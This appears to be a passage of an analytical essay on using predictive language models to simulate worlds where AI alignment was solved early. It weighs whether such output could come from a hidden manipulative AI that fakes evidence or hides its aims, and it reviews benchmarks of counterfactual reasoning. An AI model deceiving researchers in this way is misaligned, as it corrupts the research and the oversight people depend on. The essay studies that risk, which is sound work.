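The formula describes an ideal model that weighs every explanation correctly. Hubinger and colleagues show how much a model's inferences depend on background information by imagining a prompt in which Hubinger leaves the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about Hubinger might infer a move home to be near family, but the information that Hubinger grew up in the Bay Area might lead it to infer an earthquake instead.

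A model that cannot reason in this way is unlikely to imagine a hidden superintelligence or to work out what researchers would discover after decades of effort. The risk and the benefit therefore come from the same ability, but the risk may appear first. A persuasive wrong solution is easier to write than a correct one, so a model could learn to imitate a deceiver competently before it could do the research the prompt was meant to produce.

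An actual model might also treat the document as fiction, or as a prompt that somebody wrote to get a counterfactual prediction out of a language model. People have published quite a few such prompts, including Jermyn's. This explanation is probably more likely than either a sudden triumph of human research or a secret superintelligence, and it would lead the model to produce a story or a longer prompt. That output would be useless but fairly harmless, and closer to the generalities that models have mostly written in response. Hubinger and colleagues hoped to rule out this explanation by labelling all training text with its true date and web address, so that a prompt could specify a page from a particular site on a future date.

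### Honest AI researchers

Natural worlds, as Lucassen and Hubinger define them, include worlds where honest AI systems did the alignment research. These worlds get a separate row because they are easy to forget when the choice seems to be between brilliant humans and a hidden deceiver. The numbers are again only illustrative.

| Who produced the solution | Prior | Chance of meeting the condition | Prior × chance | Share |
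|---|---|---|---|---|
| People without powerful AI | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.00089 | 3% |
| Honest AI systems, working with people | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.02000 | 65% |
| A manipulative AI | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01000 | 32% |

When the prior included only people and manipulators, conditioning on something with a one in a thousand chance left natural worlds with a probability of only 9%. Moving a tenth of the prior probability to honest AI researchers raises this to 68%. The formula still holds, because honest AI only raises the average value of c among natural worlds.

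However, the result depends on honest systems being ten times as common as manipulative ones. If the same 11% were divided equally between them, manipulation would account for 82% of the solutions. The manipulators in this example always meet the condition, while the honest systems meet it only a fifth of the time, so honest systems must be five times as common to be equally likely to have written a solution. An honest AI might also try to get its work into other worlds, which would improve its chance of meeting the condition. Lucassen and Hubinger mention such friendly AI systems but leave open whether they would help enough to matter.

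A recent proof makes the honest pathway more credible. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A few years ago, the natural guess would have been that such a proof came from an extraordinary human mathematician, but now it is that a person worked with an AI. That guess is correct here, and no deceiver was involved.

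But the proof is better evidence of ability than of honesty. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians verified it with several checking programs the next day. They could do this without trusting Claude or understanding the proof, which perhaps nobody does. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version and gave up on more than 250,000 pages of "unreadable travesty of slop".

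A solution to alignment would probably have no such checker. Jermyn's prompts relied on machine-checked proofs, but Hubinger and colleagues object that people know how to formally verify almost nothing they would want from a powerful AI. A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification captures what people want. If an AI wrote 250,000 pages on how to align its successor and no program could check them, people would find it very hard to tell honest work from manipulation.

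Honest AI researchers would also make mistakes. In October 2026, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the next day the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Mathematicians can find errors like these fairly quickly. An equally innocent error in an alignment method might not show until somebody had used the method on a powerful system.

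AI is also doing more of the ordinary work of research. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October its agents completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so better choices may explain part of the gain. The results are also uneven. Udinmwen reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that the agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

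The same research suggests that people still supply much of the judgement. OpenAI's researchers complained of "AI slop" and credited humans with the sampled ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, though they said AI had helped generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. That estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings, a small example of how hard it is to judge AI work without AI.

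This evidence makes AI systems a much more likely source of an early solution than they were when Jermyn wrote. For now, they would be working under human direction, on tasks that people set and mostly check. The evidence gives much weaker support for the five-to-one ratio of honest to manipulative systems, because it comes from systems that people can still supervise. The same progress also brings capable, manipulative systems closer. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily in September 2026, just as the company described how AI was speeding up its research.

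Even a high ratio would not make the original proposal useful. People have little need for an imaginary world if AI systems are likely to be honest, because they can ask those systems to do the research directly. If the systems are likely to be deceptive, asking about the imaginary world is also dangerous. Hubinger and colleagues recognised this, writing that without some remedy the method works only "if things were already going to work".

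### Near dates

One remedy is to ask only about the near future, before anybody has had time to build a manipulative AI, but this also leaves people less time to solve alignment. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a manipulative AI already exists, rising by one percentage point a year, and that people in natural worlds have a 0.1% chance of solving alignment within one year, 8% within ten and 12% within twenty. If the model predicts a solution, the chance that it comes from a natural world is then 5% for a solution within one year, 39% within ten and 31% within twenty. Choosing a near date therefore helps only if the request is also less ambitious.

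Researchers could instead split the problem into pieces and use a separate short simulation for each. If each simulation independently has a 2% chance of containing a manipulator, there is only a 36% chance that fifty simulations contain none. The risks may not be independent, though. If the model's probability that manipulative AI exists is near 0 or 1, and the 2% reflects only its users' uncertainty about which, then running fifty simulations would be about as safe as running one.

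This doesn't work for research in which each discovery depends on the last. To build on the results of a simulated year, people would have to put them into a new prompt as if they already existed. A year's worth of research is far less likely to appear overnight than over a year, so each round makes a hidden AI a more likely explanation for the results.

### Mild conditions

Small requests keep c high. For example, a user might describe a world where researchers spent somewhat more of their time on the most important parts of alignment, and ask for their next paper. Hubinger and colleagues suggest listing conditions from the most ordinary to the most extreme, then moving down the list only while the answers keep improving. If the model cannot produce a full solution to alignment, asking for one adds risk without any benefit.

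Mild conditions probably make the method reasonably safe, but they also limit what it can achieve. Under such conditions, the model might produce work as good as that of the best human researchers, or of a large and well-organised group of them. It cannot safely produce work that no conceivable human society could, because an AI would then be the only plausible author.

### Worlds without powerful AI

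A prompt could also describe something that delays AI, such as a solar flare, a funding collapse or a disaster that destroys the factories that make advanced chips. Hubinger and colleagues even consider a nuclear war that enough safety researchers survive. Lucassen and Hubinger point out that a plan that would be appalling in reality can still make a good prompt, because a simulated plan only has to lead to someone writing down the solution.

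Conditioning on a disaster that delays AI for decades rules out new manipulative AIs, but not one that already exists and could fake the evidence of the disaster. Suppose the disaster has a 2% chance of happening, and people have a 3% chance of solving alignment in an ordinary natural world and a 20% chance after the disaster. Suppose also that manipulative AI has a 5% chance of arising later unless the disaster prevents it.

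| Chance that a manipulative AI already exists | Natural worlds, no disaster in the prompt | Natural worlds, disaster in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 36% | 80% |
| 1% | 32% | 28% |

Including the disaster in the prompt helps a great deal when a hidden AI is very unlikely to exist now, but does slight harm when the chance is 1%. These probabilities are the model's, and its users may not know them. For example, the model may have learned enough about international politics to assign nuclear war a much lower probability than its users do, which would make a prompt about nuclear war more dangerous than they realised.

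Training a model only on old text would lower the probability it assigns to a hidden AI, since nobody in 2010 had much reason to suspect one. But it would also remove most of the model's training data, including nearly everything people have written about modern AI. This drawback grows every year, because recent text is both more useful and more likely to come from an AI.

The opposite approach is to accept that the imagined world contains powerful AI and make that AI more likely to be aligned. A prompt might describe much better cooperation between companies, or claim that a particular training method had worked. Such a claim should raise the probability the model assigns to the method working, unless the model already gives it almost no chance, in which case the claim becomes evidence of a mistake or manipulation. Hubinger and colleagues regard this approach mainly as a backstop, because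 choosing which method to mention requires already having a good idea of how to align powerful AI.

### What became of the proposal

*The case for predictive models*, a post written just over a year after the 2023 paper, reports that the ideas "largely failed to gain traction" and that even the paper's authors had mostly moved on. The post's author was still working on predictive models, but on the separate problem that a prediction can change the event it predicts. For instance, a forecast that a share price will fall can cause the sales that make it fall.

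A sceptic replied that the method requires waiting for unnecessarily dangerous models. Suppose ordinary training could get a then-imaginary GPT-6 to speed up safety research tenfold. Careful prompting would get less out of the same model, so people might have to wait for GPT-8 to get the same help, and GPT-8 would be much riskier. The post's author answered that companies would build the larger models anyway. Their doing so would be a good reason to study the dangers of predictive models, but a weaker reason to rely on them to solve alignment.

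Hubinger now hopes to have AI systems do alignment research directly. The nine research directions he lists in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* include automated alignment research but not conditioning on imaginary worlds. He warns that the automated researcher would itself need to be aligned, and that people couldn't judge its progress unless they had worked on the hard problems themselves.

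The concern about deceptive authors has lasted longer than the proposal. Hubinger argues that a weak model can only play a superintelligent AI badly, so training that rewards good performance favours simpler characters, such as fictional robots. A stronger model could perform well by acting as it predicts a real superintelligence would. If it predicts a misaligned superintelligence, the resulting character could be much better at hiding its aims than the simpler ones. This could happen even if nobody prompts the model for an improbable world, because rewarding superhuman work also selects for characters that could plausibly have done it.

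## How language models go wrong when they write counterfactual worlds

A forecaster may want a language model to write the history of an early success without planning to use the solution it describes. The history then only has to show how the success could plausibly have come about. Ideally, the model would treat the success as fixed, find its least unlikely causes, and trace their consequences. For example, if the history attributes the success to a ten-year pause in AI development, the companies in it should not keep releasing stronger models every few months.

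A language model can easily skip the step of working back from a success to its causes, and instead write its usual history with an announcement of the success at the end.

### GPT-3.5 and the aeroplanes

In some of the first observations, Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was current in January 2023, the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The model wrote that "there is no single solution" and recommended defining the system's goals and developing a framework. This was a reasonable prediction, because a document with that title probably wouldn't contain a solution. When they labelled the document a technical report from the Alignment Research Center, the model instead wrote that the report presented a full solution. The output mentioned principles and strategies but didn't specify any.

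They ran both prompts at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most probable next token. Each result is therefore a single continuation and doesn't show how probable other continuations were.

Hubinger and colleagues also asked a slightly older version of the model whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date. But its judgements were erratic. It could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snowy weather in New York in July. They concluded only tentatively that the model took text about the future to be fiction. They removed an earlier example, in which a future date seemed to improve the model's answer, after further tests left them unsure the effect was real.

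Jermyn worried more about changes to the past. A prompt might describe events that should have prevented the industrial revolution, yet the model might still produce a history with aeroplanes because they are common in its training data. Jermyn therefore suggested setting conditions only for dates after the training data ends. This error is an example of premise drift, in which a text that starts from a counterfactual premise slips back to real-world facts.

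### WhatIfBench

Premise drift was a conjecture in 2022, but researchers have since measured it. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) introduce WhatIfBench, a set of 220 open questions about counterfactual worlds. They chose the questions from 611 candidates, gathered from places such as Quora, an alternate-history forum and xkcd's "What If" series. The set has 113 questions on science and technology, 79 on history and society, and 28 that mix the two.

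These questions have no single correct answer, so the test grades the explanation. GPT-5.4, another OpenAI model, splits each answer into short claims and draws labelled arrows between the claims that the answer connects. One question is what would have happened if American women had flown in combat in the Second World War. An arrow might run from "women pilots perform well in combat" to "people stop believing that only men can fight".

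GPT-5.4 then gives each answer two scores. The process score is the percentage of causal arrows for which the answer clearly states both claims and the link between them. The rubric score rates the answer from 1 to 10 on criteria written for that question, such as whether it explains the main mechanisms and acknowledges uncertainty. The final score is the average of the two.

| Model | Process | Rubric | Final | Premise drift | Causal gaps | Missing mechanisms |
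|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.9 | 63.3 | 64.6 | 14.5% | 49.3% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.4 | 54.8 | 59.1 | 30.3% | 60.6% | 34.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.4 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 38.8% | 61.9% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.8 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 35.5% | 70.3% | 29.7% |
| Qwen3 Max | 58.1 | 46.5 | 52.3 | 38.8% | 59.9% | 57.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 54.1 | 49.9 | 52.0 | 38.6% | 66.5% | 48.1% |

The last three columns cover only weak answers (those with a final score below 60), and one answer can have several faults. The rates for all answers could be much lower. For example, if a third of GPT-5.5's answers were weak, weak answers with premise drift would make up about 5% of all its answers.

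For every model, the most common fault in weak answers was a causal gap, where the answer names a consequence but leaves out the steps that lead to it. For example, "Governments agreed to a pause, so researchers had time to solve alignment" doesn't explain why the extra time was enough. Forgetting the premise therefore seems to be a smaller problem than leaving out the difficult steps between the premise and the outcome.

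All six models had higher process scores on science and technology than on history and society. GPT-5.5 scored 72.8 on the first and 57.4 on the second. This is a bad sign for scenarios about early success, which depend heavily on what governments and companies do.

The process score measures how clearly an answer states its causal links, so an answer can score well even if those links would never hold in reality. The rubric is also strict. Under it, the judge must choose the lower mark when in doubt, and a sensible answer about the women pilots got only 5 out of 10. Wang and colleagues give no score for human writers, so we can't tell whether a good historian would get 65 or 95.

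The judge, GPT-5.4, might favour its relative GPT-5.5. To test this, Wang and colleagues graded everything again with Claude Sonnet 5. The ranking stayed the same and no final score moved by more than 1.6 points. Claude Sonnet 5 scored GPT-5.5 slightly higher than GPT-5.4 had, and Claude Opus 4.7 slightly lower. Favouritism towards related models therefore doesn't explain the ranking, though both judges could still be biased towards the same kind of answer. The final scores correlated at 0.83 with human grades, compared with 0.94 between human graders.

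A prompt designed for causal reasoning raised GPT-5.5's final score from 64.6 to 67.2. It raised the process score by 11 points on history and society but lowered it by 9 on science and technology.

Wang and colleagues give no results for the stronger models released since. Those models would probably do better, because the ranking on WhatIfBench closely matches an index of general ability, with a rank correlation of 0.94. That correlation is only a rough guide, because it comes from six models.

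### The pull of known facts

Shorter questions make it easier to see when a model has gone back to real-world facts. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, give the example of asking which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. To answer, a model has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France but still use the fact that the tower is in Paris. It can fail by ignoring the premise, or by following the prompt so closely that it leaves out other facts it needs.

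One study tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 on yes-or-no questions about causes. Both models did very well when the premise agreed with what they knew. When the premise added something new and odd, accuracy fell to between 60% and 75%. One such premise was that heavy rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables, and the question was whether heavy rain improves his health. When the premise contradicted known facts, accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

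Some of those contradictory questions have debatable answers. In one, the model is told that excessive rain makes deserts expand and must decide whether such rain helps cacti grow. The expected answer is yes, but a careful person might object that so much rain would harm cacti anyway. These models therefore probably reason better than the near-chance result suggests.

Formal logic avoids that ambiguity. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues, 2025) asked 11 models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, to reason only from the premises given, even when these led to false conclusions such as "all cats are Siamese". Average accuracy was 72% when the conclusion was true in the real world and 58% when it was false. Longer chains of reasoning did not widen the gap, but some arguments involving "not" widened it to more than 30 points.

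Asking the model whether the conclusion was believable before asking whether it followed from the premises cut the average gap from 14 points to 7. Before the model writes the history, a forecaster could similarly have it list every reason early success is unlikely. The list would also show what the history has to explain.

Known facts can also influence an answer without appearing in it. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models forecasting questions from Metaculus and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. The models had probably seen the answers to some of the questions in training, while the other questions were about events after their training data ended. If the instruction had worked, the models would have forecast both sets equally well. They did much better on the questions whose answers they had probably seen, and the instruction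 removed only 48% of the difference.

Li and colleagues tested whether the later questions were harder by comparing two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, had an average squared error of 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended earlier, had 0.204. On questions that neither model could have seen, GPT-5.1 was slightly better. This makes leaked knowledge a much better explanation than difficulty.

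Reading the models' written reasoning would not have exposed the leak. Models trained specifically to reason had the larger gaps, but 98.8% of their reasoning did not mention anything after the cutoff. If someone asks one of these models how researchers would have solved alignment by 2025, training data showing that they didn't could shape the whole story without leaving a visible trace.

A success dated 2030 contradicts no recorded fact, but a model trained on recent writing about AI has learned that few people expect it. Even this premise is therefore closer to the one about Timmy's vegetables than to an ordinary premise.

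### Too similar, too neat, too hopeful

A language model's histories tend to resemble one another from run to run. This makes it unreliable to run a model a thousand times and count the pathways, which would require the model to keep to its premise and sample histories fairly. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) describes a large study of open-ended prompts by Jiang and colleagues, in which each model repeated itself and different models gave strikingly similar answers. It also cites Wenger and Kenett, who found that models' answers to creativity tests were much more alike than people's. So if four models all attribute an early success to an international treaty, their agreement may reflect a shared tendency and should not be counted as four independent pieces of evidence.

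A low sampling temperature can make this worse. At a temperature of 0.5, a model squares the probability of each possible token and rescales the results. Suppose a model names the pathway in a single token, and its probabilities match the shares in the illustrative table: 75% for an easy problem, 19% for a long pause and 6% for neither. At a temperature of 0.5, it would answer "easy problem" 93% of the time, "long pause" 6% and "neither" less than 1%. A forecaster who counted these answers would think an easy problem much more likely than the model's own probabilities imply.

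Scenario planners have long avoided sameness by choosing futures that differ. In the early 1970s, planners at the oil company Shell wrote scenarios ranging from producer countries restricting supply to no crisis, so its leaders had already thought about a disruption when the 1973 embargo came. *Polyscene* (2026) treats automated scenario planning as a diversity problem in the same way. Seeking diversity helps find pathways that a model would otherwise never mention, but it can't rank them by likelihood, because a set of scenarios chosen to differ deliberately includes improbable ones.

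A model may also prefer causes that make a good explanation. The philosopher Peter Lipton distinguished "lovely" explanations, which are elegant and satisfying, from likely ones. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) argues that language models favour lovely explanations because their training rewards text that people find compelling. Such a model would overestimate the likelihood of eventful pathways to early success, much as human readers do.

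Optimism is harder to detect, since a history of early success is supposed to be hopeful, but one can at least check whether a model's probabilities are consistent. *OptimismBench* (2026) asks how likely the good outcome is, and how likely the bad one is, in 60 everyday scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam. The two answers should add up to 100%. If a model gives the student an 80% chance of passing and a 35% chance of failing, the wording of the question has affected at least one of the figures. The same check would work for "alignment is solved by 2030" and "alignment is not solved by 2030". It can't catch every kind of optimism, because a model that answers 90% and 10% is consistent but may still be far too hopeful.

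### Rerun or fresh sample?

Forecasters often want to see what difference changing one detail of a prompt makes. Researchers disagree about what it means to ask what a model would have written given a different prompt, because the model's output depends partly on chance.

Suppose we ask a model how an early success came about, and it has a 60% chance of answering "easy problem" and a 40% chance of answering "pause". If we mention a treaty in the prompt, the chances become 30% and 70%. We run the prompt without the treaty and get "easy problem". What would the output have been if we had mentioned the treaty?

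*Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) defends the simplest answer, which is to run the new prompt. On this view, the first result has no bearing on the second, so the chance of "pause" is 70%.

Chatzi and colleagues, and separately Ravfogel and colleagues, instead hold the randomness fixed. A computer can choose a token by adding a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and taking the highest total. If the random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, the computer picks each token with exactly the probability the model gave it. The method works out which random numbers could have produced the original answer, keeps them, and changes only the prompt.

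In the treaty example, this gives "pause" a 50% chance if the original answer was "easy problem". If the original answer was "pause", the new answer is certain to be "pause", since the treaty only made that answer more probable. Averaged over the two original answers, the chance of "pause" is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 100% = 70%, the same as for a fresh sample. The methods therefore give the same overall probabilities for the model's answers and differ only in what they imply would have happened on a particular occasion.

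The standard method for working out a counterfactual is to hold the noise, meaning the background conditions, fixed. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, apply it to simple rules like y = 2x + noise. If x was 3 and y was 7, the noise must have been 1, so if x had been 5, y would have been 11. They trained small transformers on sequences of such numbers, and the models learned to do this almost perfectly from enough examples. The method works only when the rule lets us infer the noise from the result, which is rarely possible with a page of history.

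Beckers objects that the fixed-noise method needs access to the model's sampling process, which most commercial developers don't provide. The method also tends to produce answers close to the original. This can help when comparing several models, because it requires fewer samples, but it makes it harder to find small changes to the prompt that greatly change the answer.

Fresh samples are better for conditioning on early success, because the aim is to see the whole range of histories that fit the premise. To find out whether a particular success would have happened without its pause, a forecaster has to hold fixed the luck in the story, such as whether a researcher had a good idea or a vote went the right way. The forecaster has to write that luck into the prompt, because the random numbers in the sampler have nothing to do with it.

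### From an outcome back to its causes

Most of these tests require a model to work out what follows from a premise, but conditioning on early success means working out what could have led to that success. One of the five grading criteria for the WhatIfBench question about women pilots covers what earlier change could have led the American military to let women fight. The answer that Wang and colleagues print in full describes the effects on the war and on women's rights afterwards, but gives no such cause. It got 3 out of 10 on that criterion, its lowest mark. The omission is understandable because people normally use "what if" to ask about consequences, so a forecaster should ask for causes explicitly.

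Zhao, Chiu and colleagues (2023), in *UNcommonsense Reasoning*, built a test that pairs about 20,000 short situations with unlikely outcomes. The task is to write an explanation that makes the outcome more likely. In one example, the power fails as a band begins to play, yet people end up dancing in a well-lit room. GPT-4 wrote that someone in the audience lit the room with a powerful flashlight while the band played acoustically. A person wrote, "Suddenly, they found the light switch." Zhao and colleagues judged GPT-4's explanation more detailed but less likely. They considered the human explanation likely but not detailed enough to explain the outcome.

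People and the model together produced the best explanations. When GPT-4 added detail to the human version, the band's manager found the circuit breaker and restored the power. On one half of the test, readers preferred these combined explanations to GPT-4's own by 43% to 20%, with the rest tied. On the other half, the split was only 28% to 23%. The human starting point seemed to help more when the outcome was less likely, and GPT-4's explanations were less varied than people's. Both findings suggest that a forecaster should sketch several causes of early success before asking a model to fill in the details.

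Newer models do much better on this test. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4's explanations beat the human ones 84% of the time and the combined ones 61.5% of the time, compared with 56% and 33% for GPT-4o. But a language model chose the winners, and a preferred explanation need not be the most probable.

They also ran tests with a correct answer, in which the model chooses among possible explanations:

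| Task | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the event that links two sentences of an everyday story | 87.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% |
| Solve a long detective puzzle | 39.7% | 42.9% | 47.0% |
| Solve a murder from scattered clues | 68.0% | 60.8% | 92.1% |

The models did much worse when they had to combine clues from a long text, which is closer to explaining several years of AI history than the two-sentence stories are. The best human solvers got more than 80% of the detective puzzles right.

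Thinking of an explanation was also harder than recognising one. When Salimi and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a patient's symptoms and a list of possible diseases, it ranked the right one among its top three 98.7% of the time. Without the list, it included the right disease in its three suggestions only 63% of the time. This is a reason to give the model a list of pathways to early success to compare, and to ask separately for pathways missing from the list.

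In *SemEval-2026 Task 12* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a system reads several documents and picks the most plausible direct cause of a real event from a set of options, some of which are related to the event but did not cause it. This is useful practice for explaining a surprising success, but the documents contain evidence of why the event happened, and no such evidence exists for an imagined success. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), which uses a model with no knowledge of events after 1930, points out a similar difficulty with counterfactual versions of such models, whose answers can't be checked against any historical record.

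An invented world would avoid this problem, because its designer could set the probabilities. A researcher could describe the three pathways to early success as the rules of a game, give the prior and the chance of success for each, and ask a model for a thousand histories that end in success. About 750 of them should involve an easy problem, 190 a hard problem with a long pause, and 60 a hard problem with no pause. A model that wrote typical histories and added a success to the end of each would produce about 850 with a hard problem and no pause.

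## From the likeliest pathway to a decision

Suppose a model did produce a thousand histories of early success in the right proportions, with about 750 involving an easy problem. Those proportions measure only how likely each pathway is, given success. They are not enough reason to prepare for an easy problem, because a decision about what to work on depends on leverage, meaning how much a given effort would raise the total chance of success.

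### Likelihood and leverage

In the three-pathway example, the total probability of early success is 0.0267. A hypothetical campaign raises the chance of a long pause from 5% to 10% by moving 0.05 of the probability from hard worlds without a pause, which succeed 0.2% of the time, to worlds with a long pause, which succeed 10% of the time. This adds 0.05 × (0.10 − 0.002) = 0.0049 to the total. A project that raises the success rate in easy worlds from 20% to 21% adds only 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.0010, although easy worlds account for three quarters of all successes.

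Doubling the chance of a worldwide pause would probably take much more effort than the other project. On these numbers, the campaign is the better use of money unless it costs about five times as much. Changes of one percentage point are easier to compare:

| Change | Added chance of early success |
|---|---|
| Success rate in easy worlds, from 20% to 21% | 0.0010 |
| Success rate in hard worlds with a pause, from 10% to 11% | 0.0005 |
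| Success rate in hard worlds without a pause, from 0.2% to 1.2% | 0.0085 |
| Chance of a long pause, from 5% to 6% | 0.0010 |

Raising the success rate by one percentage point adds the most in the pathway with the fewest successes, because hard worlds without a pause are so common. However, a one-point increase there requires making success six times as likely, while in easy worlds it requires making success only a twentieth more likely. If the same effort raised every pathway's success rate by the same proportion, the gains would match the pathways' shares of success, and the dominant pathway would be the best one to work on.

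That assumption fails when a pathway has little room for improvement. Transformer reported that Garriga-Alonso had left AI safety work because current methods looked sufficient, which is in effect an argument about leverage. If easy worlds already succeeded 95% of the time, they would account for 93% of all successes, but even perfect work on them could add only 0.005 to the overall probability of success, about as much as the pause campaign. Nobody can make the problem itself easier, but governments can choose to pause.

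In a discussion of *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of superintelligent AI, one commenter asked whether it was more valuable to improve the odds in worlds with only a three-year window or to make a pause more likely. In the example, the five-point increase in the chance of a pause is worth as much as raising the success rate without a pause from 0.2% to about 0.8%. Someone who thinks researchers could achieve that higher success rate with fewer resources than it would take to make a pause more likely should prefer the research, even though most successes would still come from easy worlds.

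For the same reason, the low price of deliberate delay in the Manifold market on why things turned out okay is not an argument against working for delay. The price may be low simply because traders doubt that a delay will happen.

### Playing to one's outs

People who expect to lose sometimes plan only for the worlds where they could still win. In the card game Magic: The Gathering, a player who is far behind can try to limit the damage, but this usually just postpones defeat. The player can instead identify the cards that could still win the game, known as outs, and play as if one will come. Ladish (2022), in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, recommends this attitude to people who think AI will probably destroy humanity.

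Suppose careful play wins 1% of the time whatever card comes next. A gamble wins half the time if the next card is one of two particular cards among the forty left, and loses otherwise. The gamble wins 2.5% of the time overall, so it is the better choice even though it nearly always fails.

The reasoning is sound when the ignored worlds end equally badly whatever anyone does, because they then add the same amount to every option's expected value and cannot change which option is best. It can go wrong when it also ignores worlds where one's own plan fails but another plan would have worked.

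Playing to one's outs may mean spending most of the time looking for them, for example by searching for new alignment methods, talented researchers or policies that allow more time. Ladish does not advise betting on one clever scheme. Any plan that works will probably need several things to go right, so Ladish thinks it is reasonable to work on one of them even if the others look unlikely.

Several commenters replied, one of them emphatically, that nobody knows all of humanity's outs the way a Magic player knows the deck. People who gamble on the outs they can see may ruin others they haven't noticed, and it is much easier to invent a plan that does great damage than one that solves the problem. Ladish offered the limited reassurance that people inclined to rash plans tend to carry them out badly.

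Another commenter considered a player whose out is that the next few turns will be less devastating than they look. Such a player should nearly always make ordinary good moves. The same applies to early success, because the problem was easy in three quarters of the successful worlds, and in those worlds a desperate gamble could spoil a position that ordinary work might have won.

The card game also leaves out the harm that winning might involve, since its worst win is better than its best loss. Outside a game, a drastic action that causes a lot of suffering might be justified if it improves humanity's chances by 2%, but not if it improves them by 0.02%. In *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, Speyer compares extreme cases to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens something so terrible that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying. If the chance of survival were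 small enough, appealing to how wonderful the future could be would be the same kind of argument.

Speyer doubts that the chance is so small, because a person's best model can give a much lower figure than the person would reach by considering everything they know. Suppose a pessimist's model gives success a 0.1% chance, but there is a 10% chance that the model is wrong, in which case success has a 20% chance. The overall chance of success is then 2.1%, and the model is wrong in 96% of the cases where success occurs. The pessimist's most important outs may therefore be missing from the model.

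### Yudkowsky's warning

In *MIRI announces new “Death With Dignity” strategy*, a post on the outlook at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky said he thought humanity's chance of survival was close to zero. He worried that people who felt this way would adopt one hopeful assumption after another, reasoning that if an assumption was false, everyone was doomed anyway, and he objected to planning for unlikely success like this. The post appeared on April 1, 2022, and its title was a joke, but Ladish had heard Yudkowsky make most of the same points on other dates.

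Yudkowsky proposed that people try to help humanity "die with dignity", by which he meant improving its odds of survival even when the improvement was too small to save it. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* presents this as changing a person's goal but not their beliefs. A commenter on Ladish's post recalled Yudkowsky saying that a planner can assume something improbable about once before doing so becomes a bad idea.

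An example shows why the number of assumptions matters so much. Suppose the chance of success is 5% without a plan, and the plan raises it to 55% if all its assumptions hold. Each assumption has a 20% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true. In the last column, the plan also lowers the chance of success from 5% to 4% if any assumption fails, perhaps by using up researchers or public goodwill.

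| Assumptions | Worlds the plan serves | Overall gain if harmless elsewhere | Overall gain if harmful elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10 points | 9.2 points |
| 2 | 4% | 2 points | 1.0 points |
| 3 | 0.8% | 0.4 points | −0.6 points |
| 4 | 0.16% | 0.08 points | −0.9 points |

A project that adds one point in every world is much worse than the plan with one assumption but better than the plan with three. Someone who takes the assumptions for granted, however, sees a gain of 50 points in every row. The rule of making about one assumption fits these numbers well, though a second would be reasonable if it were likely to be true or if the plan did no harm in worlds where the assumptions are false.

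*Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”* (Raemon, 2024) describes three junior alignment researchers slipping into this kind of thinking. They had to plan the complete solution to a level of the puzzle game Baba Is You before making a move. Each decided that the level looked impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true, then gave that assumption about a 70% chance. Each tried three times, with a new assumption each time, and all nine assumptions were wrong. If the assumptions had been independent and the stated probabilities right, the chance of all nine being wrong would have been about 1 in 38,000.

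Their reasoning had some basis, because every level of the game has a solution. Suppose a player initially gives an assumption a 10% chance of being true, and thinks that if it is false, there is a 5% chance that the level can be solved some other way. Learning that the level has a solution should then raise the assumption's probability to 69%. If the chance of another solution is really 50%, the probability should rise to just 18%. The players had probably mistaken their failure to think of another solution for evidence that there was none.

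Puzzles are deliberately counterintuitive, and three people are a very small sample. A later group that included more experienced and more pessimistic people did better, and one of them solved the level on the first attempt. But alignment researchers have less information than the players did. Nobody has guaranteed that their problem has a solution within reach, and they may not find out quickly that an assumption was wrong.

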